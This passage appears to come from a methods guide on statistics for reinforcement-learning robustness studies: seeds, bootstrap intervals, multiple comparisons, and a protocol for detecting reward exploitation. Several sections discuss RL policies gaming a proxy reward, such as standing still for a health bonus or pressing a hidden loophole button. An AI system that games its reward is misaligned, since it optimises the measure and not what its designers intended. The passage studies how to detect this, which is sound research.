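If five policies are tested on 100 episodes each, their mean returns have a standard deviation of 1,000, and the returns within each policy have a standard deviation of 500, then the standard error of the overall mean is 448. Treating all 500 returns as independent gives 50, about nine times too small. Running 10,000 episodes per policy would only reduce the standard error to 447, whereas training five more policies and testing all ten on ten episodes each would reduce it to 320.

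Many episodes from one policy are the right evidence for a claim about that policy. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to detect as early as possible when an agent already in use starts to do worse. They ran one fixed HalfCheetah agent for 5,000 episodes under each of several changes to gravity, mass or the penalty for effort. Their test can detect a fall in this agent's reward, but it can't establish whether another agent from the same training method would lose as much. They also found that rewards within an episode stay correlated for hundreds of time steps, so the time steps aren't independent data.

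Too few episodes can make the measurement of even a single policy imprecise. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot simulation benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and notes that a success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. With 100 episodes, the uncertainty is about ten points.

Counting perturbation levels as independent samples is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Testing five policies at eight pole masses gives 40 averages, but they come from only five independent policies. The safe method is to reduce each policy's curve to a single number, such as the area under it, and calculate the interval from those five numbers.

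### Worst cases and perturbations chosen afterwards

A worst-case score is the lowest of several noisy estimates, so chance has probably pushed it down. Suppose a method's true mean return is 3,000 under all ten perturbations tested, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 300. The lowest of the ten will average about 2,540. Testing more perturbations would lower this average further, even if the policies stayed the same. When the same policies produce all ten estimates, the errors are partly correlated and the bias is smaller.

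Patterson and colleagues discuss the reverse of this problem, in which researchers try many settings and report the best score. They suggest choosing the setting in one stage and measuring its performance with new seeds in a second. To estimate a worst case this way, a researcher would find the most damaging perturbation with one set of policies, then report the return of a new set under that perturbation. The first stage may pick the wrong perturbation, so the reported return can be slightly better than the true worst case.

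Choosing perturbations after seeing the results is harder for readers to detect. If two methods are equally robust and a researcher compares them under 20 unrelated perturbations, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Reporting only a perturbation with such a p-value would make one method look more robust.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons the threshold is 0.0025. A permutation test of five seeds against five can't produce a p-value below 0.008, so no result could pass that threshold. With this many seeds, a result can pass the corrected threshold only if there are six comparisons or fewer. A researcher with few seeds is therefore better off naming one or two perturbations in advance than testing 20 and correcting for them.

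Patterson and colleagues show that selecting seeds can also change a result. They repeated a published comparison on HalfCheetah, in which SAC had outperformed DDPG over five runs. With 30 runs, SAC's average matched the published one only after they added an initial period of random actions that the original paper hadn't mentioned, and their runs still varied more than the published ones. Keeping only the best five of the 30 runs brought the results closer to those published. This does not show that the original researchers selected their seeds, because five unselected runs can also agree by chance. The DDPG baseline was a bigger problem. When DDPG was tuned and neither method started with random actions, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

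### A handful of similar tasks

More seeds make the estimate for each task more precise, but they don't show what would happen on other tasks. Suppose a defence improves retention by 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 on four tasks, all measured without error. The mean is 0.105. If the four tasks were a random sample from a wider set, a 95% t interval for the average improvement over that set would run from −0.06 to 0.27, so the defence might not help on average.

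The tasks in these studies are not a random sample. Hopper and Walker2d run in the same simulator, reward forward speed and staying upright, and can end an episode early if the robot falls. A defence meant to stop agents from standing still to collect the health bonus might work on both tasks but have no effect on Pendulum. Counting success on Hopper and Walker2d as two independent confirmations therefore overstates the evidence.

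Agarwal and colleagues calculated one set of confidence intervals on 55 Atari games that accounted only for variation between runs, and another that also accounted for the choice of games. The second set was much wider. With four or five tasks, it is more honest to report each task separately and limit the claim to those tasks.

Patterson and colleagues go further and doubt that ranking algorithms on a few benchmarks is worthwhile. They prefer experiments that explain why an algorithm fails, using a task built to isolate the cause. For reward exploitation, researchers can learn more from one task with a known loophole and a known true reward than from five standard benchmarks where nobody has measured the true reward.

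### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

The interquartile mean has become common in studies with few runs, largely because of Agarwal and colleagues. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less between samples than the median.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling. A computer draws n scores at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The stratified version, for studies with several tasks, resamples each task's runs separately and then combines them. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were about as reliable as they should be with ten runs on each of 26 games.

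Neither the interquartile mean nor the bootstrap can make up for having only three seeds on one task. A quarter of three is less than one, so the interquartile mean either drops no scores and equals the ordinary mean, or drops one at each end and equals the median. In a bootstrap resample, all three draws are the lowest score with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that the 95% interval leaves out at the bottom, and the same holds at the top, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores are symmetrically distributed, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time. For the earlier example of 95, 100 and 105, the bootstrap interval is 95 to 105, which is narrower than the t interval of 88 to 112.

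Agarwal and colleagues also found that the stratified intervals were too narrow with three runs per game, even when combining 26 games. For a single game, bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games they were still too narrow at 30.

The interquartile mean can hide the few policies that exploit their reward. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space, and on a grid with a cliff, some learned to immediately jump off. Patterson and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean mainly for combining many tasks, where a few very easy or impossible ones would otherwise dominate.

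They also suggest reporting a tolerance interval, which describes the spread of the policies' scores and not just their mean. It is a range that contains, with 95% confidence, the scores of, say, 90% of all policies the method would produce. Without assumptions about the distribution of scores, this takes many seeds. A researcher needs 29 to be 95% confident that at least 90% of future policies will score above the lowest one seen so far.

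### Tests or intervals

Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers to report confidence intervals and avoid significance tests. A test sorts results into significant and not significant, and readers often take "not significant" to mean "no difference". In their data, SPR's improvement over another algorithm was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, though more runs showed that it was real. With enough data, even a trivial improvement will be statistically significant.

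Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, a significance threshold below 5%, a correction for multiple comparisons, and a power calculation to choose the number of seeds. In one of their examples, two groups of five runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah gave p = 0.031 and a bootstrap interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564, so both methods wrongly found a difference between identical algorithms. When they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into groups of five, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They first advised against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 seeds and raised the minimum to 50 a year later.

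The two positions are closer than they look. A 95% t interval for the difference between two methods excludes zero exactly when the matching t-test gives p below 0.05. The interval is better to publish because it gives the test's result and also shows how large the difference might be. Deciding how many seeds to train still takes a power calculation. Agarwal and colleagues discuss the bootstrap mostly for large sets of tasks, while Colas and colleagues mostly consider one task at a time. A study of CartPole and Hopper fits the second case, so Welch's method is the safer default.

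Patterson and colleagues also prefer intervals to tests, but their PuddleWorld example shows that both share the same main danger. If ten runs contain none of the rare failures, both the test and the interval will be wrong. Plotting every policy's score is easy and lets readers judge whether the distribution has a second peak or a long tail.

### When a few seeds are enough

Researchers who use three seeds often argue that large effects don't need many, and for some claims they are right. One policy is enough to show that a reward can be exploited, provided that someone has measured the policy's true reward and watched what it does. More seeds would show how often training finds the exploit.

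A few seeds can also settle a comparison when the methods' outcomes don't overlap. On Ant, the full method of Daneshmand and colleagues reached the target return on all ten seeds, and none of five rival methods reached it on any seed. An exact test against each rival gives a p-value of about 0.00001. If the results had been equally one-sided with four seeds per method, the p-value would have been 0.029, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but with three it would have been 0.10.

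The argument that a large effect needs only a few seeds fails when the only evidence of the effect's size comes from the same three seeds. An effect is large relative to the spread between seeds, and three runs give a poor estimate of that spread. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the estimate. The argument works better when the spread is known from earlier work with many seeds, or when training and the environment are both fully deterministic, which is the exception Patterson and colleagues allow.

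A few seeds are also not enough to show that nothing happened. A robustness study is usually meant to show that a policy kept its reward, and a test of a defence against exploitation is usually meant to show that no policy exploited anything. Finding no significant drop across three seeds supports neither claim. To show that a policy kept its reward, the whole confidence interval for the loss in reward has to lie below the largest acceptable loss, which usually takes more seeds than detecting a big drop.

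### A protocol for a small laboratory

The plan below tests whether a perturbation reveals reward exploitation. It uses one task that takes little compute and has a loophole added on purpose, such as the Reacher arm with a hidden button described earlier.

1. Before training, write down the proxy reward, the true reward, the suspected exploit and the smallest difference that would matter. Name one perturbation that disables the exploit but leaves the task possible, and one ordinary perturbation for comparison, such as a heavier arm.
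2. Train ten policies on the proxy reward and ten on the true reward as a pilot. Use the spread between seeds, not the size of the observed effect, to calculate how many seeds the full study needs, and then round up generously. For many cheap tasks, 20 per group is a reasonable minimum.
3. Train the full number with new seeds, using separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. Keep every run, including those that fail to learn.
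4. Freeze the policies. Test each one on 100 episodes in the unchanged environment and under both perturbations, with the same starting states for every policy wherever the perturbation allows it.
5. Average the episodes, so that each policy has one proxy return and one true return in each condition. Subtract each policy's perturbed proxy return from its nominal one to get its drop.
6. Compare the drops of the two groups with a Welch interval for the difference. Correct for having two perturbations by using 97.5% intervals. Report retention ratios only as a supplement, and only where the returns are positive.
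7. Using a threshold on the true return fixed in step 1, count how many policies in each group exploit the reward, and give a Wilson interval for each rate. Publish a table with every policy's scores.

With 20 seeds per group, the full study takes 40 training runs. Tomilin and colleagues report 13 minutes per run for a simulated arm on a graphics processor. At that speed, the 40 runs would take less than nine hours, and the pilot would add a little over four. Testing takes 12,000 episodes, but this usually takes little computation because the policies are no longer learning. The study could detect a difference of roughly one standard deviation between the groups' drops. If no policy in a group exploited the reward, the true rate of exploitation for that group could still be as high as 16%.

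Patterson and colleagues argue that a laboratory without the computing power for a sound experiment should run a different experiment rather than a smaller version of the same one. A team with enough computing power for only three runs on a large walking robot could study its question on CartPole instead and train 50 policies there. If the question is about the robot itself, the team could study one trained policy closely, running it for thousands of episodes and measuring the true reward, and limit its claims to that policy.
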